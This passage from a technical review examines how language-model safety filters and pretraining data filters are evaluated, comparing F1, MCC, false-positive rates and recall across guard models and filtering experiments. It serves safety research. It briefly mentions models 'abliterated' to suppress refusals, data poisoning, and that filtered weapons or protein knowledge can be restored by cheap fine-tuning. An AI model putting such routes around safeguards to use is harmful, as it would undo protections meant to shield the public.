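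The evidence for this is very weak. The test set held 532 harmless prompts, so the false-positive rates correspond to one false alarm and five. Their 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.005% to 1.0% and 0.3% to 2.2%. A paired comparison is fairer because both versions classified the same prompts, but it isn't significant either, with a p-value of 0.13 if the two versions share a false alarm and 0.22 if they don't. The recomputed scores are uncertain for the same reason. With no false alarms, the main version's F1 at 0.1% prevalence would have been 0.97, and with two it would have been 0.33.

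The two training sets differed in size as well as class mix. Both held about 1,168 harmful prompts, so Chu and colleagues had in effect balanced the classes by discarding 92% of the harmless ones. If the balanced version also trained for about one pass through its data, it had about 73 updates instead of 508. Any of these differences could explain its lower average precision.

The shift in probabilities could account for the rest. Raising the harmful share from 7.18% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 13, so in the ideal case a score of 0.5 from the balanced version corresponds to 0.07 from the other version. A threshold of about 0.93 for the balanced version would have made the two comparable. Leaving the threshold unadjusted would produce the same pattern of higher recall and more false alarms.

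A third version was also balanced but left out the harmful prompts that a language model had made by rewriting harmless ones. It raised nine false alarms to the main version's one, a statistically significant difference (p ≤ 0.02). But it was trained on only 1,078 prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class mix either. The team generated the 633 model-written prompts before splitting the data, which could have caused leakage between the training and test sets. The published counts suggest that all of them ended up in training, so the harmful test prompts were probably all written by people.

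The 7.18% rate isn't really natural either. Chu and colleagues point out that it is similar to the share of toxic prompts that Lin and colleagues found on the Vicuna demo, but nearly half of their own harmful prompts are machine-written, and most of the others come from discussion forum titles. In the 21,012 distinct prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot, they found only 48 harmful ones, or 0.2%, after labelling the 930 picked out by automatic scores. Most of the harmless prompts had low toxicity scores, so the false-positive rates could be higher on traffic with more borderline requests.

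Using class weights on all 16,267 prompts would have tested the effect of the class mix without discarding any. About 1,200 harmless prompts were apparently in neither the training set nor the test set, and testing on them too could have made the false-positive rates more precise.

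## What do makers of language-model filters report, and on what data?

Developers of guard models usually report F1, averaged over public test sets in which harmful items are far more common than in ordinary traffic. Some also report a false-positive rate, few give confidence intervals, and none of those discussed here uses MCC as the headline metric. When Mishra and colleagues tested guards on responses of which 3.56% were harmful, most had a much lower F1, partly because harmful responses were rare and partly because the guards had learned different definitions of harm. Companies that run filters can also measure how many extra requests a filter refuses on live traffic, but this doesn't show how much harm it misses.

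### What the developers report

Developers compare many newer guards with Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from Alibaba. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports F1 on seven sets of English prompts, seven sets of English responses and several sets in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses the same seven English prompt sets. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present ARBITER, a guard that generates arguments for both a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before classifying it. Their follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), presents LR-GUARD, which is faster because it doesn't write the arguments out.

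In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, the reasoning that models write before answering, and final responses. One guard, listed as GPTSafeGuard with 20 billion parameters, is apparently OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a small, fast prompt filter and deliberately balanced their data.

| Guard | Headline metric | Test data | Harmful share | Also reported |
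|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Average F1 | Seven English prompt sets, and others | 7% to 100% | F1 in two modes |
| HaloGuard | Average F1 | The same seven prompt sets | 7% to 100% | Precision, recall, FPR |
| ARBITER | F1 | Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat | 54%, 44%, 7% | Precision, recall, FPR, spread over three training runs |
| LR-GUARD | F1 | The same three sets | 54%, 44%, 7% | Precision, recall, FPR, spread over three training runs |
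| gpt-oss-safeguard, tested by Wu and colleagues | F1 | Prompts, reasoning, responses | 57%, 46%, 45% | FPR, miss rate |
| Reflex-Guard | F1 and recall | Its own collection | 56% | Precision, AUROC, FPR for one classifier |
| Five classifiers tested by Mishra and colleagues | AUPRC and F1 | Responses from seven models | 3.56% | Precision, recall, intervals for AUPRC |

The shares for Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are calculated from ARBITER's published precision, recall and false-positive rate. The same three figures are enough to calculate MCC, which neither the ARBITER paper nor the LR-GUARD paper reports.

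"F1" doesn't always mean the same thing in these papers. *GLiGuard* (2026) averages it over nine benchmarks for prompts and responses. PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing filter, has an average prompt F1 of 0.894 in that paper and 0.870 in the Qwen3Guard report, which uses a different selection of test sets. *RealGuard* (2026) reports "weighted F1" first, which can mean weighted by test set or by class. If the weights are class sizes, a filter that flags nothing scores 0.985 when 1% of items are harmful.

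*BanglaShield* (2026), on a guard for Bangla prompts, reports more of what an operator needs. Its main score is F1 averaged over four classes, but it also gives the share of unsafe prompts that the guard would let through. It computes confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, each using the same prompts for every version it compares.

### What an average F1 hides

The share of harmful prompts varies widely across the seven prompt sets used in the Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard averages. It is about 7% in ToxicChat, 31% in OpenAI's older moderation set, 44% in WildGuardMix and 54% in Aegis 2.0. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so no filter can raise a false alarm on them.

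A filter that flagged every prompt would have a perfect F1 on those last two sets and an average of 0.65 over the six sets just named. (The seventh is an earlier version of Aegis.) The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma averages 0.70 on the same six. On the TRACE prompts, flagging everything would score about 0.73. Six of the 18 guards scored lower, including Llama Guard 4 at 0.67, while gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.87.

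A guard can score below 0.73 and still be useful. A guard that caught half of the unsafe prompts with no false alarms would have an F1 of only 0.67, but it would be an excellent filter for real traffic. Wu and colleagues call F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments, but it favors guards that flag freely when more than half the items are harmful.

The share of harmful prompts in a test set also affects how difficult the set looks. The HaloGuard developers call ToxicChat the hardest of their seven test sets because the smaller model has its lowest F1 there, 0.835. But a filter with that model's average recall (90.5%) and false-positive rate (4.3%) would have an F1 of about 0.73 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on WildGuardMix. The model's actual F1 on ToxicChat is higher than its average error rates would give, so the low score is more likely due to the rarity of harmful prompts than to difficult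 prompts.

Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The published average uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. The largest version averages 0.900 this way, but only 0.862 with strict mode on every set and 0.863 with loose mode, both below PolyGuard-Qwen's 0.870. The lower figures are more realistic for an operator, who has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels.

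Loose mode did better on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, where harmful prompts are the minority, and strict mode did better on the other five. Differences in labelling policy probably contributed, but the class mix alone would tend to produce this pattern, because false alarms lower F1 more when harmful items are scarce. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a new guard, LLaDA-Guard, with existing ones. Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC but a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, so it ranked prompts well but its cut-off didn't suit those two sets.

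The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix gives the clearest example of a misleading F1. Its MCC and the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Test set | Harmful share | Recall | FPR | F1 | MCC | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 54% | 0.92 | 38% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 0.86 | 6% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.88 | 5% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

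The guard has a much higher F1 on Aegis 2.0 than on ToxicChat, but a lower MCC. It flags 38% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, which would make it unusable, and only 5% of those in ToxicChat. The high false-positive rate on Aegis 2.0 is partly due to a difference in labeling policy, since a version trained on Aegis 2.0's own labels flags 13% of the same harmless prompts. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, F1 would be no higher than 0.04 at any of the three false-positive rates in the table.

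WildJailbreak is even more lopsided. About 90% of its prompts are harmful, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.95. AprielGuard has an F1 of 0.96 and flags 31% of the harmless prompts, while ARBITER has an F1 of 0.98 and flags 8%. Their false-positive rates differ by a factor of about four, but their F1 scores differ by only 0.02.

### What the extra figures reveal

ARBITER and LR-GUARD have published error rates, so readers can reconstruct their results on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat test set must contain 362 harmful prompts and 4,721 harmless ones. The versions trained on ToxicChat compare as follows.

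| | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 327 | 107 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LR-GUARD | 309 | 65 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

LR-GUARD scores higher on both metrics. But ARBITER catches 18 more harmful prompts with 42 more false alarms, so it's the better filter for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 2.3 false alarms. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, ARBITER would raise about 180 more false alarms for each extra harmful prompt it caught, and many more people would prefer LR-GUARD.

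The difference in F1 may also be noise. Islam and colleagues report that LR-GUARD's F1 on ToxicChat had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three training runs. This measures variation due to the random seed used in training, but not variation due to the choice of test prompts. With 362 harmful prompts, the 95% interval for LR-GUARD's F1 runs from about 0.81 to 0.87. A paired test could settle the question, but it requires both guards' decisions on each prompt, not just the totals.

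Reporting more than F1 can also expose mistakes. The *HaloGuard 1.0* report gives two sets of error rates for its larger model. One has a false-positive rate of 3.5% and a miss rate of 9.6%, and the other has 4.7% and 7.7%. Accordingly, the abstract says that the extra capacity improved precision rather than recall, while the results section says that it mainly reduced misses. F1 is 0.92 for both sets, so a reader who saw only F1 would not notice the discrepancy.

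Reflex-Guard's figures are also inconsistent. Its best classifier has a precision of 0.952 and a recall of 0.959 at a threshold of 0.25. On a test set with 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, that means about 124 false alarms. Yet Ahmed and colleagues also write that no harmless prompt in the test set scored above 0.027, which would mean no false alarms at that threshold.

Even a correct false-positive rate applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. HaloGuard's smaller model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts on the seven English benchmarks. In the developers' multilingual evaluation, it flags 22% of harmless English prompts, 63% of those in Southeast Asian languages and 69% of those in Indic languages. The developers attribute the high rates in the last two groups to limited training data, but that doesn't explain why the English rate is about five times the benchmark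 rate.

Long inputs raise the false-alarm rate further. HaloGuard can split a long text into overlapping windows and flag the whole text if any window looks unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about four windows. If each had an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, the guard would wrongly flag about 16% of safe texts of that length. The real figure is probably lower because overlapping windows share content, but the benchmark rate for short prompts still understates the rate for long texts.

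### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

Most of these test sets have labels for prompts, but the corpus Mishra and colleagues built has labels for responses, and the difference between the two is large.

The 6,000 prompts came from four public sources. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, supplied ordinary requests, and AdvBench supplied 520 direct requests for harm. Two more collections supplied other harmless prompts and 2,658 prompt injections, which are meant to override a developer's instructions to a model. Seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered every prompt. A language model then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It gave no clear verdict on 56 of the 42,000 prompt-response pairs. Of the remaining 41,944, it judged 1,535 (3.66%) harmful.

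The labels on prompts and responses agreed for 50.46% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06, which is little better than chance. The totals show that nearly all the disagreement came from malicious prompts with safe responses, which made up about 49.4% of pairs. Only about 0.1% combined a harmless prompt with a harmful response. Used as a filter for harmful responses, the prompt label would have a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.07.

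Some of this mismatch arises because about 84% of the malicious labels mark prompt injections, many of which ask for nothing dangerous. The rest arises because the models usually refuse or answer safely. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 led at least one model to respond harmfully. The models also differed in ways that a label on the prompt can't reflect. Exactly one model responded harmfully to 159 of the 509 prompts, while all seven did so for only 18. Harmful rates ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

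A guard can therefore score well under one definition and barely beat chance under another. WildGuard, an open guard for prompts and responses, has an F1 of 0.89 on the prompts in its own test set. When Mishra and colleagues used its verdicts on prompts alone to predict harmful responses, its average precision was 0.041, compared with 0.036 for random scores.

TRACE shows how much the choice of models affects the share of harmful responses. Wu and colleagues also collected responses from open models, but 45% were unsafe. Two of the four models were "abliterated", meaning edited to suppress refusals, and most of the unsafe prompts used attack techniques. The data therefore include plenty of harmful examples for measuring recall, but precision measured on them is a poor guide to a filter's precision on ordinary models.

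### Rarity or a different definition of harm?

Mishra and colleagues tested five existing classifiers on 6,998 prompt-response pairs, 249 of them harmful. When given both the prompt and the response, the classifiers had a precision of 0.06 to 0.50 and an F1 of 0.11 to 0.60. Fine-tuning on the training pairs raised F1 to between 0.65 and 0.81.

Harmful items were equally rare in both tests, so rarity alone can't explain this improvement, but it can magnify the effect of a high false-positive rate. The table below gives false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall. The last two columns show the F1 that the same error rates would produce if half the pairs were harmful.

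| Classifier | F1, off the shelf | F1, fine-tuned | FPR, off the shelf | FPR, fine-tuned | F1 at 50% harmful, off the shelf | F1 at 50% harmful, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 injection detector | 0.15 | 0.70 | 25% | 1.5% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 7.8% | 1.1% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| WildGuard | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
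| LAYA | 0.11 | 0.65 | 31% | 1.7% | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning raised F1 by an average of 0.39 on the real test set. With balanced classes, the average gain would have been 0.21, so the rarity of harmful responses accounts for a little under half of the 0.39 gain.

A different definition of harm probably explains most of that remainder. The DeBERTa detector looks for prompt injections, and Prompt Guard 2 also screens prompts, so neither was built to judge a response. WildGuard was built to judge responses, and fine-tuning barely helped it. But fine-tuning also taught the classifiers what text from these four sources looks like, and the researchers chose each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data from the same sources. Nobody has separated these effects from the change of definition. A new threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Llama Guard 3's AUPRC, which doesn't depend on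 the threshold, rose from 0.25 to 0.89.

Rarity explains more of the gap between these results and guards' scores on public benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an average F1 of 0.80 on its English response sets. WildGuard's F1 fell to 0.60 on the new corpus but would have been 0.83 with balanced classes, so rarity can account for the entire drop. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.25 and would have been 0.59 with balanced classes, so rarity accounts for roughly three quarters of its drop.

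These results depend on the judge's labels. Two people checked 1,050 pairs and marked 161 and 103 as harmful, while the judge marked 163. The judge agreed well with the first annotator (a kappa of 0.83), but the published totals imply that it marked about 25 of the 889 pairs this annotator considered safe as harmful, or 2.8%. If that rate held for the whole corpus, most of the 3.66% labelled harmful would be mistakes. The true rate is probably lower, because the checked pairs contain four times the usual share of harmful responses and may well include more borderline cases. Checking a random sample of the pairs that the judge marked as harmful would show roughly how many are mistakes.

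The 249 harmful test pairs also provide less information than 249 independent pairs would, because many share a prompt. Seven models answered each prompt, and across the corpus, prompts that drew any harmful response drew one from three models on average. The test set therefore probably contains only about 80 to 90 distinct prompts that led to harm. The 95% interval for the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3's AUPRC, 0.84 to 0.93, is too narrow if it treats all pairs as independent. The classifier's lead over the other four, whose AUPRC was at most 0.71, is large enough to remain clear with a wider interval.

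### What live traffic can measure

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The version meant for practical use targeted information about chemical weapons. Anthropic measured its false alarms on production traffic from Claude.ai, where it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused far more because its developers put robustness first.

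Production traffic has two advantages over a benchmark. It contains the real mixture of easy and difficult harmless requests, and Anthropic hadn't trained on it, since the harmless training examples came from contractors. The result also reflects how the output filter works in practice. The filter updates its score after every token and stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold, so a long answer has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one.

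If almost no one asks about chemical weapons, nearly all the extra refusals are false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Then a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter causes 3,800 extra refusals, so at most 2.6% of those refusals are correct. The filter may flag more than 3,800 requests, because the model would have refused some of the flagged requests anyway.

An average false-positive rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few users. The same paper reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. These questions are the hard negatives for a chemical-weapons filter. A chemist would therefore get many more refusals than the average user.

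The unit and the sample size also matter. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.38% per message would affect about 7% of 20-message conversations. A small rate also takes a large sample to estimate precisely. In 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points is only 19 extra refusals. Even if there had been no refusals without the filter, the 95% interval for the rise would run from 0.24 to 0.59 points.

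Refusal rates don't measure how much harmful content a filter misses. For example, a filter that flags nothing adds no refusals but misses all the harmful content. Anthropic's rerouting figures for Fable 5 have the same limitation. Estimating recall would require labels for requests the filter let through.

Developers can, however, use live traffic to find out which of two filters catches more harmful requests. They can run both on the same requests, let only one of them act, and have people label only the requests that either one flags. If one filter flags 70 harmful requests and the other flags 50, the first has 1.4 times the recall of the second, because both recalls are calculated from the same unknown total of harmful requests. The comparison can't show whether the two recalls are 0.98 and 0.70 or 0.14 and 0.10, because requests that both filters miss are never labelled.

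## How does the choice change when the classifier filters training data?

When a classifier filters training data, its errors matter only through their effect on what the trained model learns. A false alarm removes one useful document from a collection of millions or billions, which usually has little effect. A miss leaves a harmful document for the model to learn from. Raising recall is therefore often worthwhile even when it adds so many false alarms that F1 or MCC falls. Experiments with filtered training data mostly support this, but none properly tests which metric best predicts what the model will learn.

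### Two thresholds on a million documents

Suppose a developer has a million documents, 1,000 of them harmful, and considers two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 700 | 980 |
| Harmful documents left | 300 | 20 |
| Harmless documents removed | 200 | 20,000 |
| Share of harmless documents lost | 0.02% | 2% |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.05 |
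| Recall | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| MCC | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Both metrics are much higher at the high threshold, but the low one leaves in a fifteenth as many harmful documents and keeps 98% of the harmless ones. The low threshold is better if leaving in one harmful document is worse than losing about 71 harmless ones. At the high threshold, removing one more harmful document would raise F1 only if it meant losing fewer than two more harmless ones.

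Losing 2% of the harmless documents matters even less if the developer has spare text to replace them, but more if text is scarce. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained for long enough benefit even from text that quality filters would discard. They conclude that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They studied quality filters, not harm filters, but their result means a developer can't assume that discarded text was worthless.

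False positives do much more damage when a classifier collects rare text than when it removes it. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses a classifier that searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it finds 9,900 of them along with 10 million documents in other languages, so the collection is useless. If the 10,000 documents were harmful and the classifier removed everything it flagged, the developer would lose only 0.01% of the harmless text. F1 is about 0.002 in both cases.

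### Removing knowledge about weapons

A low F1 can matter little when a classifier filters training data, as with the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built to remove biology relevant to biological weapons. Its first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. On a labelled set in which about 36% of documents were relevant, the blocklist had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.44, for an F1 of 0.61. Flagging every document would have given an F1 of 0.53. The blocklist's MCC, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.34.

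They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they filtered the data with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from the higher-quality data used in the final stage of training. For others, they added the classifier, which put some of the flagged documents back and reduced the share removed in the final stage to 5%. They set the classifier threshold very low, at 0.0105, to avoid misses.

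| Filter, main training | Filter, final stage | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35% | 26% | 57% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 37% | 25% | 56% |

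Guessing would score 25% on either set of biothreat questions. All four filters considerably reduced the model's knowledge of biothreats, without a clear loss of general knowledge. The differences between the filters are probably noise, since a score on the 868 multiple-choice questions has a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

The blocklist's precision on the real training data must differ from 0.44, because the test set was full of hard negatives. The blocklist flagged about 69% of the irrelevant documents in the test set, but at most 8.4% of the irrelevant documents in the main training data. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed only 0.94% of the main training documents. If those were roughly the relevant ones, about eight of every nine documents the blocklist removed were false alarms. The general scores still barely changed.

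Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on synthetic documents. A language model wrote the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, and the harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. A large model prompted with written rules had the highest F1, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

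The large model took too much compute to run on the whole training set, so the team used the small one, alone or followed by the large one. The combination was the worse filter, slightly raising the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones used to measure F1. There may also be a simpler reason. If the second classifier reviewed only documents the first had flagged, it could put harmful documents back but couldn't catch any the first had missed.

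Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The drop erased a third of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with about 42% for the blocklist on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues drew replacement documents from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents. They don't report what share of documents the filter removed, so it is hard to compare how much data the two filters discard.

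Developers of commercial models often publish even less. The data filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data among the things removed, but doesn't give error rates or the share of text removed. The report postpones detection tailored to each type of harm until future models.

### Does a higher F1 give a better data set?

To answer this, researchers have to filter the data with different classifiers and train a model on each filtered data set. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come closest. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They took six classifiers with F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.89 on web text, set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 20% of tokens, and trained a series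 of models on each filtered data set. Models trained on data filtered by better classifiers generally knew less medicine for a given level of other knowledge.

This shows that classifier quality matters, but it can't show which metric to use, because all the metrics rank classifiers the same way when every classifier flags the same number of items. Testing the metrics would require filters that they rank differently, such as those at the two thresholds in the table above.

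Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 for their main results, but they also varied the threshold of their best classifier so that it removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. In larger models, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, although it also made the models somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford recommend lowering the threshold when a classifier is poor and there is plenty of compute, because a large model can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. Maximising F1 is therefore not the right way to choose a threshold for that purpose.

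F1 was also misleading for comparing document filtering with token filtering. The document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89, but filtering tokens worked far better. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the compute to match the medical knowledge of the model trained on filtered documents, and only one seven-thousandth to match that of the model trained on filtered tokens. The document classifier was good at recognising documents that were mainly medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents contained a few medical sentences, which even a document classifier with a perfect F1 would have left in.

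In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied misses and false positives separately, as a comparison of metrics requires. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the content to remove, and simulated filters with many combinations of recall and false-positive rate. Their published charts for the full range of combinations show only how filtering compares with another method. They do plot filtering's own results for changes in misses alone, and the model's knowledge of Spanish rose quickly when even a small share of the Spanish text got through.

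None of these experiments involved a rare class. About a fifth of the tokens in Rathi and Radford's data were medical, and around half of Shilov and colleagues' stories were in Spanish. The evidence supports putting recall first, but it gives little indication of how much recall a filter needs when one document in a thousand is harmful.

### How many harmful documents can remain?

Expected cost normally assigns the same cost to every miss. This is reasonable when a filter blocks responses, because each harmful answer does its own damage. In training data, however, the first few documents on a subject probably add more to a model's knowledge than the next few hundred, as the Spanish experiment suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that each halving of the harmful documents reduces the model's knowledge by the same amount. Going from 1,000 documents to 300 is 1.7 halvings and going to 20 is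 5.6, so the last few points of recall would be worth more than the first fifty.

The number of harmful documents left may also matter more than the share. If 0.1% of documents are harmful, a filter with a recall of 0.98 leaves 20 of them in a collection of a million and 20,000 in a collection of a billion. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, so they infer that larger models need more accurate filters. That may not hold for ordinary documents about virology, which, unlike planted documents, aren't designed to have an effect.

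Other experiments found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford saw this with medical text, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) saw it with protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size mainly because the unfiltered ones improved faster. The filtered models still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, improving about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. So a larger filtered model can have a bigger gap and still predict these effects better than a smaller one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much recall filters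 need for larger models as an open question.

Shilov and colleagues propose a method that makes the classifier's misses less harmful. During training, text labelled as harmful changes only a small, reserved set of the model's parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. Harmful text that the classifier missed mostly changes the same parameters, so deleting them also removes much of what the model learned from that text. In one test, the classifier missed 144 million Spanish tokens, and the final model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

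Even perfect recall doesn't guarantee a harmless model. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, 16.6% of one model's test outputs were unsafe although its training data contained no images labelled unsafe. Using a text encoder designed for safety reduced this share to 9.6%, which suggests that part of the problem came from the original text encoder, which the filter didn't change. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

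People who have the model's parameters can also put the filtered knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50. Restoring the largest protein model cost at most about $80 in computing. Collecting suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing. *DETER* (2026) reports much weaker protection for medical knowledge, since its largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers.

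*DETER* adds a second use of the classifier's scores. After removing the highest-scoring 20% of the text, the developer trains the model to be worse at predicting the part of it that scored in the top 5%. This raised the amount of text needed to recover to 2.09 million tokens. Using two thresholds makes sense because wrongly training a model against a useful document is probably worse than leaving that document out.

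### Errors that cluster in one subject

F1, MCC and expected cost all count errors without regard to subject. In the million-document example, 20,000 false alarms spread evenly would remove 2% of the documents on each subject, which would hardly affect the model. If they all came from 25,000 harmless documents about viruses, the filter would remove 80% of the harmless documents on that subject. The second case is closer to what happens, because the classifier is more likely to flag a harmless document if it resembles harmful ones.

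Shilov and colleagues measured this damage by removing biology from Wikipedia training data. One filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and a broader one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each model's knowledge as the compute needed to reach the same level by training on unfiltered data.

| Subject tested | Compute needed, biology removed | Compute needed, neighbouring subjects also removed |
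|---|---|---|
| Biology | About 5% | About 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography and history | 110% | 115% |

The broader filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology only slightly but greatly reduced its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Knowledge of culture, geography and history improved because the freed training time went to other articles. An average over all harmless subjects could therefore hide the loss in the neighbouring subjects, or even show a gain.

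Misses can cluster too. Suppose the 1,000 harmful documents cover 50 topics with 20 documents each, and the filter misses 300. If the misses are spread evenly, six documents remain on each topic. If they cluster, all 20 remain on 15 topics. Clustering is worse if a model needs ten documents to learn a topic, but better if it needs only three. The number needed presumably depends on the model and on how much each document explains.

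A filter can have uneven effects even when its labels are good. Maiwald and colleagues identified viral proteins using database records of each protein's source organism rather than a classifier's guesses. In their largest model, removing those proteins lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, where the correlation fell by 0.342; for the family that includes influenza, it fell by 0.018. A developer worried about influenza would learn almost nothing useful from the filter's recall or the average result.

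### Harmless text about particular groups

The best-documented clusters of false alarms come from older filters for toxic and sexual content. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites 2021 research that found that blocking pornography in web data also removed text connected with LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes two other 2021 papers in which detoxifying training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities. Words that name a group often occur in abuse of that group, so a word list or a weak classifier easily treats the words themselves as evidence of harm.

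The problem has persisted since those early filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The strategies reduced harmful content but also worsened the underrepresentation in the data of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 5,000 of the million documents are harmless texts by or about members of one group, and the filter with the low threshold removes 1,000 of them. The group loses 20% of its text while everyone else loses 1.9%, and the overall rate is still 2%. To detect the difference, a developer has to measure the share removed from a sample of harmless text from each group. The same check works for subjects such as virology.

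*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that toxicity filters made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback if the developer later wants to turn that model into a safety filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, than for tendencies such as rudeness. Rathi and Radford's results fit this view. After training to refuse medical questions, a model that had never seen medical tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford argue that a model can easily distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, whereas toxic text consists largely of words the model has seen in harmless contexts.

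## Which findings from toxicity and abuse detection hold for language-model filters?

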